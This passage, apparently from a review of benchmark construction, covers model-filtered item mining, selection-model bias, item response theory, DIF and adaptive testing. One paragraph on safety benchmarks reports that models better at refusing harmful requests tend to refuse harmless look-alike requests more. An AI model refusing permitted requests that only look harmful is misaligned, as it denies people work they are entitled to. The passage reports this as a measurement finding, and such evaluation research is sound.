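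To test for bias against a developer's models, the researchers set aside that developer's model on the panel and kept only the sentences that at least two of the other four had misjudged. They rescored every model on this smaller set, which is easier for all of them, and calculated how much more the scores of the developer's models rose than those of the rest. Scores are correlations between a model's judgments and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 is always wrong.

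| Developer | Panel model | Extra gain without the panel model's vote | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

The original selection had noticeably lowered the scores of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI models, given that the best model on the benchmark scores only 0.36. It had little effect on Google and OpenAI models, which include some of the strongest. Burkert and colleagues conclude that the top scores are not artefacts of the panel.

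The xAI result is the clearest evidence that the penalty extends to other models from the same developer. Grok 4.1 Fast isn't on the leaderboard, so the whole effect is on Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which weren't used in the selection. Among Meta's models, the effect was just as large after the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick itself. The lack of an effect for OpenAI may be due to GPT-4o's age, since a GPT-5 model might no longer make the same mistakes.

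The check probably understates the bias. Burkert and colleagues chose the final set by ranking sentences on how many of the five models they fooled. The final set included 62% of the sentences that fooled two models and 81% of those that fooled three. A sentence that had fooled two other models was therefore more likely to be included if it had also fooled Llama. Ignoring Llama's result afterwards doesn't remove that advantage. The researchers acknowledge that they worked from the final set and did not repeat the selection on all the candidates.

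Other results from M-GATE suggest that most of the difficulty isn't specific to the panel. On sentences that fooled two panel models, the median score of the models on the leaderboard was 0.19. On those that fooled four or five, it was −0.35, so most models were wrong more often than right. These groups contain different proportions of ungrammatical sentences, which makes the exact figures unreliable, but sentences that fool several models clearly tend to fool others too.

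Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for the opposite bias in *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They kept a request only if at least two of five models had refused it. Because refusing is the right response, this rule selects requests that some of the models handled correctly, which could inflate the scores of those models' families.

Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families with three models from other developers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 15 models averaged about 7.3 and the other three averaged 6.2, but a rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.30). They attribute the higher scores to better safety training, noting that only the Claude and GPT families scored well above the outside models, while Gemini and DeepSeek scored below them.

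This result is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable bias. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 points, which is almost no advantage, to 2.11 points, which is a very large one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test has little power because it includes only three outside models. Family averages can't settle the question either, because families differ in safety training as well as in their part in the selection. A better check would compare each family's results on requests that qualified without its vote with its results on requests that needed its vote.

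They also tested whether models had an advantage on conversations written by their own family. After adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty, they found no significant effect for Gemini or Qwen, but Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude. Using a model to build a benchmark can therefore affect the scores of models in the same family, and may lower them rather than raise them.

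Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, ran their filter again with a different model. Each question describes something without naming it, such as a mountain, and asks for a calculation based on its properties. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded those that it could answer from memory or with a browser and other tools. They then repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick on the same candidates:

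| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Survived the gpt-oss-120b filter | 113 |
| Survived the Llama 4 Maverick filter | 193 |
| Survived both | 89 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that 79% of the gpt-oss set also survived the Llama filter and that all 89 shared questions had the same answer keys in both sets. They conclude that the filter model mainly sets the difficulty. The matching keys don't support this conclusion, because a program computes each key before any filtering.

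The overlap only partly supports their conclusion. If the filter model only set the difficulty, the weaker filter would fail every question that the stronger one failed. But Llama, the weaker filter, correctly answered 24 of the 113 questions that gpt-oss-120b had failed. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but the two models' knowledge probably also differs. Conversely, more than half of the Llama set would not appear in the gpt-oss set.

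The rerun compares which questions survived, but not how models score on them. The published scores give some reason to compare scores too. GPT-5.2, which comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, identified the thing described more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (82.1% versus 77.4%) but reached the correct final answer less often (about 11% versus 18%). The filter removed questions that gpt-oss-120b could solve, and GPT-5.2 might have solved many of the same ones. GPT-5.2 may also be worse at looking up exact figures. Scoring both models on the 193 questions from the Llama filter would help decide between these explanations.

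Researchers can also use one developer's models at several stages of building a benchmark. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 3,920 programming problems. One DeepSeek model wrote the problems and their solutions. A smaller DeepSeek model attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers dropped the problems it solved every time. A third DeepSeek model then checked for mismatches between the problems and their tests.

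The filter is mild. A problem that the small model solves 90% of the time still has a 65% chance of surviving, so the filter should do little harm to other DeepSeek models. The other two steps could favour them if they understand problems more easily when a related model wrote and approved them. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which did the checking, scored 50.2% on the finished benchmark, close to o3 at 51.1% and Claude Opus 4 at 52.4%. These scores are consistent with either no bias or opposing biases that cancel out.

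Tracking scores after each stage, as Chou and colleagues do, can separate the effects of the stages. If DeepSeek models' scores fall relative to other models' after the difficulty filter and recover after the quality check, the cause of each change is fairly clear. But the first stage has no earlier scores to compare against. To find out whether the problems favoured DeepSeek models from the start, a builder would need another model to write a second set from the same source code.

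### Whether mined items still represent the field

A mined set can be fair to all models and still be a poor sample of its field. It omits any skill that every general selection model has mastered, even if professionals use that skill every day. A later model that lacks the skill would lose no points. Phang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, a test built to defeat one model may stop measuring the ability it was meant to test.

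The study by Kaushik and colleagues helps to locate the cause. They made three training sets of equal size from the same passages. One contained ordinary questions, another a random sample of the questions that workers had written to fool BERT, and the third only questions that did fool it. After training on each set, models answered questions from an existing collection:

| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
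|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful only | 34.5% | 41.4% |

Asking people to write difficult questions made little difference. When trained only on questions that BERT had failed, BERT scored 12 points lower and RoBERTa 9 points lower than when trained on the random sample. Mining a pool involves the same filtering. This is indirect evidence about benchmarks, since the experiment measured what models learned from the questions. Still, filtered questions that closely resembled the ordinary ones should have prepared the models better for ordinary questions. A higher share of faulty questions in the filtered set could explain some of the drop.

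M-GATE allows a more direct comparison because Burkert and colleagues also tested five models on 541 sentences that linguists had approved but the benchmark had left out.

| Model | Sentences left out | Benchmark sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

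GPT-5.5 nearly matches the best model at spotting grammatical errors in the 541 sentences outside the benchmark, although its benchmark score alone makes it look barely better than a coin toss. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because at most one panel model got each of the 541 sentences wrong, which makes them easier than a random sample.

Burkert and colleagues reply that their benchmark is meant to measure the "demanding tail" of grammar, not everyday grammar. That is a good answer if people interpret the scores that way. The table also shows a benefit of selection, since four of the models score within 0.05 of one another on the easier sentences but span 0.18 on the benchmark. A company choosing a model to check legal translations may care more about rare errors than about common ones that every leading model catches.

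Phang and colleagues are also less negative than their title suggests. They accept that filtered tests are harder for all models and expect some changes in ranking when only difficult items remain. They cite work in which training on adversarial questions gave better results after many rounds of collection. This suggests that the questions may become less narrow over several rounds as writers turn to new weaknesses, although that evidence, too, is about training.

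Phang and colleagues are more concerned about disputed items. Five people had labelled each item in the MNLI and SNLI tests. The stronger the adversary, the less those people agreed about the items that survived its filter. Some of these items may be ambiguous, and others mislabelled or easy to misread. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. That could work for judgments about language. For a drug dose or a legal deadline, a builder normally needs one defensible answer, so it is better to clarify or remove the item.

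### Matching the remedy to the fault

No single change to the method fixes all of these problems, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

The selection models' own scores are the easiest to deal with, because the builder can leave them out of the ranking or list them separately with a warning. Phang and colleagues likewise advise against using the model that filtered a test to measure how hard the test is. Leaving out the selection models matters less if nobody needs to rank them. Burkert and colleagues kept the leading models off their main panel, although they used two of them to break ties.

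Models from the same family as a selection model need a further check, as the Grok results show. Before scoring Google's models, for example, the builder repeats the selection without any Google model. The repeat has to start from the whole pool, or the excluded family will still have influenced which items are available. On a medical benchmark, the builder should remove both Gemma and MedGemma, because Gemma affects the general side of the filter and MedGemma affects the domain side. The builder can repeat the selection from the stored answers, without new model runs.

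Each family then has a slightly different mined set, so their raw scores aren't comparable. The builder can instead compare each family with a fixed group of outside models on that family's set. This check is impossible in a field with only one good domain model, because removing that model from the selection leaves none that can answer the questions.

If the items mainly reflect errors peculiar to one model, the builder needs to use more models for selection. For this reason, the experts who wrote Yandex's medical and legal tests worked from the errors of several models. Extending the equal-models example gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose every general model fails the same 86 of the 1,000 items, and each also independently fails 12.5% of the others. Each model then scores 80%, and any two share half their errors, as before.

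| General models that must all fail | Items kept | Score of a new general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 88 | 2% |

With three selection models, a new model of equal ability scores nearly as low as they do, so the bias almost disappears. This improvement depends on the models making their remaining errors independently. If the second and third models are near copies of the first, the result stays close to the top row. Adding models also doesn't remove disputed items. Phang and colleagues found that human agreement fell with every kind of adversary, so they don't expect a mixed group to prevent it. Items with wrong answer keys are also among those that every model fails, so the smaller set needs at least as much expert review.

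Even a varied panel is only one of several the builder could have chosen, so the builder can repeat the selection with different panels to find out how much the choice matters. Six general models and four domain models allow 120 panels of three general and two domain models (20 × 6). For each panel, the builder rebuilds the mined set from stored answers and scores only models from families outside that panel.

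If one evaluated model beats another under nearly all the panels that exclude both models' families, the choice of panel hardly affects that comparison. If it wins under only slightly more than half, the builder shouldn't rank one above the other. Because the panels share many models, the spread of results measures sensitivity to the choice of panel and isn't a confidence interval. The reruns also show how often each item is selected. An item that qualifies under only a few panels probably depends on the peculiarities of one or two models, and the builder can drop it or send it back to an expert.

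None of these changes makes the mined set representative of the field. The builder also needs a random sample of the pool, checked by experts in the same way as the mined items. This can be the sample used to test the domain models before mining, if the builder keeps those items out of the mined set. Evaluated models then answer both sets. The random sample estimates their performance across the pool, and the mined set shows in more detail how they do on questions that general models tend to miss.

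## Selecting questions with item response theory

Hard-boundary selection requires someone to divide the models into two groups, but item response theory (IRT) does not. IRT uses the models' answers to estimate each model's ability and how sharply each question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A benchmark builder can then keep the questions that separate them most sharply. When the domain models are weaker overall, however, this can discard the questions that hard-boundary selection is meant to find.

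### Counting what an item separates

The simplest measure of an item's discrimination is the number of pairs of models it separates, where one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and an item that k of them answer correctly separates k × (12 − k) pairs. An item that all twelve models answer correctly separates none, and one that six answer correctly separates 36, the maximum.

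Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and counted the pairs:

| Models that answered correctly | Items | Pairs each item separates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 |

The 134 items in the last row are a third of the benchmark but account for 68.9% of the separated pairs. Every model passed 143 of the 148 items in the top row. Pall concludes that writing questions to cover a field and writing them to separate models are different goals.

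The count ignores which model in each pair answered correctly. With six general and six domain models, a perfect hard-boundary question separates 36 pairs, but so does a question with a wrong answer key that only the six weakest models match. The count also depends on the marking. When Pall marked the same answers once by matching text and once with another model as judge, the two rankings of the models were not positively correlated (−0.27). Text matching rejected 99 answers from one model, and the judge accepted 93 of them. Some questions that seem to separate models by how well they understand regulation may therefore separate them by how they phrase an answer.

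A correlation between success on the item and total score takes direction into account. For right-or-wrong items it is called the point-biserial correlation:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ is the average total score of the models that pass the item, M₀ is the average for those that fail it, s is the standard deviation of all the totals, and p is the share of models that pass. The result is positive when better models tend to pass. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* leaves the item itself out of the total, so that the item can't raise its own correlation.

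The format of a question affects this measure. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, one type of multiple-choice item had an average correlation of 0.61, while true/false items averaged only 0.25, probably because a weak model can guess half of them correctly. 40 of the 871 items had no correlation because every model passed them.

Joshi, Yin and colleagues used the correlation to build DatBench, a reduced version of 33 sets of questions about images (*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, 2026). They tested 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and prioritized the items with the highest correlations. In their example, 40% of the items provided about 90% of the total discrimination (the sum of the correlations). That figure is probably too high for new models, because they used the same 27 models to choose the items and measure the result.

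Joshi and colleagues rank items with negative correlations last and call them "anomalous". They suspect the cause is shortcuts in the text, sensitivity to the prompt, or questions that leaked into training data. They also reserve up to 20% of each subset for items that every model fails, so that later models can be tested on them, after a stronger model has checked the answer keys. They acknowledge that choosing items one at a time can let in two near-duplicates, since both can score highly.

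### A curve for each item

IRT replaces the total score with an estimated ability, θ (theta), and describes each item by a curve that gives the chance of success at every ability. The two-parameter model uses

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Fitting software uses the table of answers to estimate the models' abilities together with each question's difficulty and discrimination. Evaluators usually set the scale so that the models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

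If a question has a = 1.5 and b = 1, a general model at θ = 0 answers it correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 0.18, and a domain model at θ = 2 does so with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. With thresholds of 0.25 for the general model and 0.75 for the domain model, this is a hard-boundary question.

A builder who wants to measure ability precisely chooses items by their Fisher information, which for this model is

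I = a² × P(1 − P).

An item's information is largest where θ = b, because an answer is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). Thirty items like this one would measure the general model's ability with a standard error of about 0.32.

A much steeper item, with a = 4 and the same difficulty, gives a surprising result:

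| Ability | P, a = 1.5 | Information, a = 1.5 | P, a = 4 | Information, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (general model) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 (domain model) | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The steep item separates the two models almost perfectly but provides less information about the exact ability of either one. Nearly all models around θ = 0 fail it and nearly all around θ = 2 pass it, so the builder can't use it to rank models within either group. To rank the general models as well, the builder needs items with difficulties near those models' abilities.

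### Why the method can reject hard-boundary questions

The worked item assumes that the domain model is abler than the general model. If the general model's ability is 2 and the domain model's is 0, the two-parameter model can't describe a question that only the domain model passes. As Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, when the discrimination parameter *a* is positive, an abler model has a better chance on every item. Software that requires *a* to be positive will push it towards zero for such a question, and other software will make it negative. In both cases, a builder who keeps the items with the highest *a* will lose the question.

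This situation is probably common, because many domain models are smaller and older than the leading general ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that when a statistical model extracts one dominant ability from many benchmark scores, that ability mostly reflects the size of the language models. A small medical model would score low on such a scale even if it knew a lot of medicine.

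In the invented example below, five general and five domain models have taken a broad test and a toxicology test. The last two columns show their answers to two more items. One is the antivenom question, in which a child needs the same dose as an adult. The other has an outdated answer key, and only some weaker models give the answer it lists.

| Model | Broad test | Toxicology test | Antivenom question | Item with outdated key |
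|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 1 | 90 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| General 2 | 85 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| General 3 | 80 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| General 4 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| General 5 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Domain 1 | 65 | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| Domain 2 | 60 | 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Domain 3 | 55 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Domain 4 | 50 | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain 5 | 45 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| **Correlation with broad test** | | | **−0.87** | **−0.43** |
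| **Correlation with toxicology test** | | | **+0.70** | **−0.61** |

The antivenom question looks even worse than the item with the wrong key when each is correlated with scores on the broad test, and DatBench's rule would rank both last. The antivenom question is excellent when the toxicology test is used instead, and only the item with the wrong key still has a negative correlation.

Safety tests show the same conflict in real data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. On a single safety scale dominated by refusals, many sound questions about harmless requests would have negative discrimination.

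Negative items are still worth examining closely. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that if one ability drives all the answers and every item discriminates equally, then every pair of items is positively correlated. A negative correlation therefore suggests either a faulty item or a second ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an item as bad if it draws on skills outside what the test is meant to measure. By that standard, the antivenom question is bad in a test of general reasoning but good in a test of toxicology. A builder can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right, so an expert should read the item before anyone deletes it.

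A within-field score solves the problem only if it comes from a random sample of the pool. In a mined set, nearly every item favours the domain models by construction, so the items correlate with one another and all appear to discriminate well. A within-field score also fails to catch an error in the answer key if the domain models make the same error, because their answers to that item would look exactly like their answers to the antivenom question.

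### Allowing for more than one ability

A builder can also fit a model with several abilities. With one general ability and one for toxicology, the chance of success becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − c))),

where a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability and c sets how hard it is. Suppose an item has a₁ = 0.3, a₂ = 1.5 and c = 0. A general model with abilities of 1 and −1 has a 23% chance of success, and a domain model with abilities of −1 and 1 has a 77% chance. Both a values are positive, so nothing about the item looks anomalous.

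Estimating more than one ability requires enough data to tell the abilities apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three, which they interpret as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. Even with 134 models, they couldn't clearly decide between two factors and three. With ten models, a builder is better off computing a broad score and a field score, as in the table above.

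Even with several factors, one may mostly reflect model size. Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities produce the scores with some measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen tasks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. Matched pairs are a simpler way to control for size.

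The latent space item response model (LSIRM) takes a different approach and doesn't require anyone to decide what the abilities are. It places every model and every item on a map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows:

log-odds of success = θ + β − distance,

where β is the item's easiness and the log-odds is the logarithm of P / (1 − P). For example, take an item with β = 0.5. A general model with θ = 2 at a distance of 4 has log-odds of −1.5, or an 18% chance. A domain model with θ = 1 at a distance of 0 has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance. These are the same chances as in the two-parameter example, but now the general model is the stronger one overall.

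Luo and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. In a separate test with 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of held-back answers, even after the researchers accounted for each model's results by task and by correct answer.

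However, a cluster on the map isn't necessarily a field of knowledge, because items often sat near others with the same correct answer. On Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model did the reverse. These models may have given the same answer every time, although the data record only whether each answer was correct. This is the same problem as UltraMedical's preference for "jargon". A builder who uses the map should label the items by correct answer before looking for topics.

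Correcting for such habits greatly changes the ranking. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of each score associated with particular correct answers, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. It isn't clear that the corrected ranking is better. In a separate test with 17 models, they compared rankings based on option letters with one based on the options' full text, and a similar correction lowered the agreement from 0.98 to 0.88. The map is more useful for finding groups of items to investigate than for adjusting scores.

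### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. People who write tests for humans use DIF to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose wording makes it harder for second-language speakers. For a benchmark, the two groups can be general models and domain models.

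The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by their scores on the other items and compares the groups within each band. It combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

In each band, A and B are the numbers of domain models that got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same for general models, and N is the number of models in the band. An α of 1 means no DIF, and a value above 1 favours the domain models. (Some software reverses the direction.)

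Suppose 30 domain models and 60 general models have taken a toxicology test, and a builder checks two of its items:

| Score on the other items | Domain models | General models | Item 1: domain right | Item 1: general right | Item 2: domain right | Item 2: general right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Middle | 10 | 20 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| High | 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
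| **All** | **30** | **60** | **21 (70%)** | **24 (40%)** | **18 (60%)** | **27 (45%)** |

Each band contains 30 models, so N cancels out. For item 1,

α = (2×20 + 6×11 + 13×5) / (3×5 + 4×9 + 2×10) = 171 / 71 ≈ 2.4.

Among models with similar toxicology scores, the domain models' odds of success are about 2.4 times those of the general models. The Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, classifies a ratio of 2 or more as a large effect.

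For item 2, α is exactly 1 because the two groups have the same pass rate within each band. The domain models lead by 15 points overall only because more of them are good at toxicology in general.

DIF therefore differs from the gap in pass rates, D − G, that hard-boundary selection uses. The item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 has a gap of 64 points but no DIF, because its curve is the same for both models and their difference in ability explains the whole gap. An item on which the two groups tie has DIF in favour of the domain models if the general models are much stronger on the matching test.

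The matching score determines what DIF can reveal. If the builder matches models on a broad test, most toxicology questions should favour the domain models, which only confirms that those models are better at toxicology. If the builder matches them on a random sample of toxicology questions, the items that still favour the domain models are unusual. They may test a topic that the domain models' training covered especially well, or they may reflect a leaked question or an answering habit. A builder who wants questions that domain models can answer should select by the gap between domain and general models, and use DIF to find items that need review.

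The calculation fails for the clearest hard-boundary questions, which every domain model passes and every general model fails, because B and C are zero in every band and the formula divides by zero. It also fails if the two groups have no scores in common, because no band contains models from both.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses DIF to compare students with six chatbots on a 22-item chemistry test and the mathematical part of a university entrance exam. It uses both Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression. The regression predicts success on an item from the test-taker's score, their group, and the interaction between the two. The interaction allows a group's advantage to grow, shrink or reverse as scores rise.

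On the chemistry test, Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression flagged ten of the same items but disagreed about the direction on all ten. Zeinfeld and colleagues take some of the Mantel-Haenszel results as evidence that DIF can point the opposite way from the raw gap. That can happen, but a reversed sign in the calculation is a more likely explanation here. Chatbots averaged about 76% and students about 71%, so matching on overall score should change most comparisons only modestly. Yet the Mantel-Haenszel results label one item as favouring chatbots even though 92% of students and 48% of chatbot attempts got it right, and all 17 chemistry items the method flagged pointed against the raw gap. The logistic regression directions are more believable. They show chatbots doing relatively well on rule-based questions about oxidation and conservation of mass, and relatively badly on diagrams and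 long calculations.

Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran placebo tests with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, so no real group difference existed. Over 50 runs, Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items at least once, and a few in 10% of the runs. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but flagged three chemistry items in at least 16% of the runs. All three had correlations of 0.11 or less with the rest of the test. They recommend logistic regression for items where this correlation is at least 0.20.

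That recommendation doesn't transfer directly to hard-boundary selection. The study calculates the correlation among students only, which here would mean calculating it among general models only. If every general model fails an item, their scores on it don't vary, so the correlation is undefined and the rule can't approve the item. The study also used only six chatbots, running each 20 times and treating the results as 120 test-takers.

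### How stable the estimates are

Repeated runs make a model's result more precise, but they don't show how other models would behave. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) emphasises this distinction and reports simulations in which the error in a and b was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct models. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models, and a field with five domain models can't get the same reduction by running each one 100 times.

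Each model provides more information if the evaluator can see the probability it gives to the correct option. In the simulations, adding 50 models with such probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. This assumes that the probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong answers and measure the same thing. Evaluators can't see these probabilities for many commercial models.

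Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the stability of item discrimination by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting the two-parameter model to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination (a) in one half and checked their values in the other. Those items kept 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set. Part of the drop is regression to the mean, since some items had the highest values by luck.

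Items that divide the models perfectly are another cause. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. With few models, a perfect division can easily occur by chance. Hard-boundary selection makes the problem worse when the domain models are more able than the general ones, because it selects items that divide the models this way.

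The remedy is to add a prior, which assumes that extreme values are unlikely and pulls estimates towards the usual range. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Some of this improvement comes from less exaggerated values in the first half, so it doesn't prove that the priors picked better items. Still, a builder who fits IRT to fewer than a few hundred models should use priors.

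Joshi and colleagues chose the simpler correlation for DatBench because they thought a stable IRT fit would need hundreds of varied models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, however, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to estimate four values for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 models. The four values were a, b, the chance of success by guessing, and the highest success rate that even very able models reach.

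Twelve models can produce at most 4,096 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so many of the items must share a pattern. The answers alone give no reason to assign different values to items with the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues refitted the network on random subsets of the items and report good stability, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. But they kept the same 12 models each time, so the check doesn't show what would happen with other models. They also assume a single ability, which would hide the conflict between general and domain models.

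Even a precise estimate of an item's parameters depends on which models answered the item. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately, using records from about 6,500 models. The average discrimination, a, was 1.93 for high school government and politics but 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of 270 items had no discrimination. Most of the models were older and did poorly on the mathematics, so newer models might produce quite different values. When a is close to zero, the difficulty, b, is also unreliable, because the curve is almost flat and can cross 50% far outside the models' ability range.

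Translation changes the estimates too. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied IRT separately to each language version of two benchmarks, using just over 100 AI models. They measured agreement between languages using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language ranks the items identically. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, W was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where unrelated rankings would give about 0.09. Refitting on separate halves of the AI models gave similar values within a language, so random error is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

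Dhar and colleagues then kept the half of the items with the most information and checked whether this smaller test ranked models in the same order as the full one. On translated MMLU questions in the same language, choosing items by difficulty alone reproduced the ranking of new models perfectly in the median case. Adding discrimination lowered the correlation to 0.83, and a random half gave about 0.7. On MGSM, choosing by both difficulty and discrimination did no better than a random half. When they applied a selection made in one language to another, choosing items by average accuracy worked as well as the simplest IRT model.

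They also tested for DIF between each language and English, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU items had become significantly easier or harder relative to the rest. A builder who translates a mined set therefore can't assume that its hard-boundary questions will remain so, and should measure both groups' pass rates again in the new language.

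## Adaptive tests, and when each method fits

Mining and IRT selection both produce a fixed set of items that every model answers in full. Some of those items will be far too easy or too hard for a given model, so its answers to them reveal little. An adaptive test instead picks the next item based on the model's answers so far. It needs a calibrated bank, a pool of items with estimated difficulties and discriminations. Those estimates come from the answers of earlier test-takers, usually other models, called the calibration models.

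### The adaptive loop

The loop, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes it, has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, usually the average.
2. Give the unused item that has the most information at the current estimate.
3. Mark the answer and update the estimate and its standard error.
4. Stop if the standard error is below a chosen limit. Otherwise return to step 2.

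Suppose a bank has items at every difficulty from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, all with a discrimination of 2. The most informative item is then the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. Before the test, the evaluator assumes abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test stops when the standard error falls below 0.45.

| Step | Current estimate | Difficulty of the item given | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
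|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Wrong | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | Right | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.25 | Wrong | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Without the starting assumption, the estimate after two right answers would be infinite, since no ability is too high to explain them. The final estimate is still rough, and the true ability could easily lie between about −0.1 and 1.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take at least 11 items. An item with a difficulty of −2 would hardly help, because a model with an ability of 0.76 almost always gets it right. It would take more than 60 such items to provide as much information as one well-matched item.

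Adaptive tests used in practice add some safeguards. The procedure in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) chooses each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type of item, and gives a minimum number of items before it can stop.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on a confidential bank of 2,815 Chinese medical exam questions that more than 40,000 medical students had already answered. Each model took the whole bank and then an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate fell to about 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

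Most of this saving comes from accepting a less precise estimate, and much less from choosing items well. In simulations with a similar stopping rule, adaptive selection needed 58 items and random selection needed 89. Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive test and the full bank ranked all 38 models identically. A builder shouldn't expect the same result, because several models were only 0.01 apart on the full bank and the adaptive estimates had a typical error of 0.15, large enough that some of those models should have switched places.

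### Fluid Benchmarking

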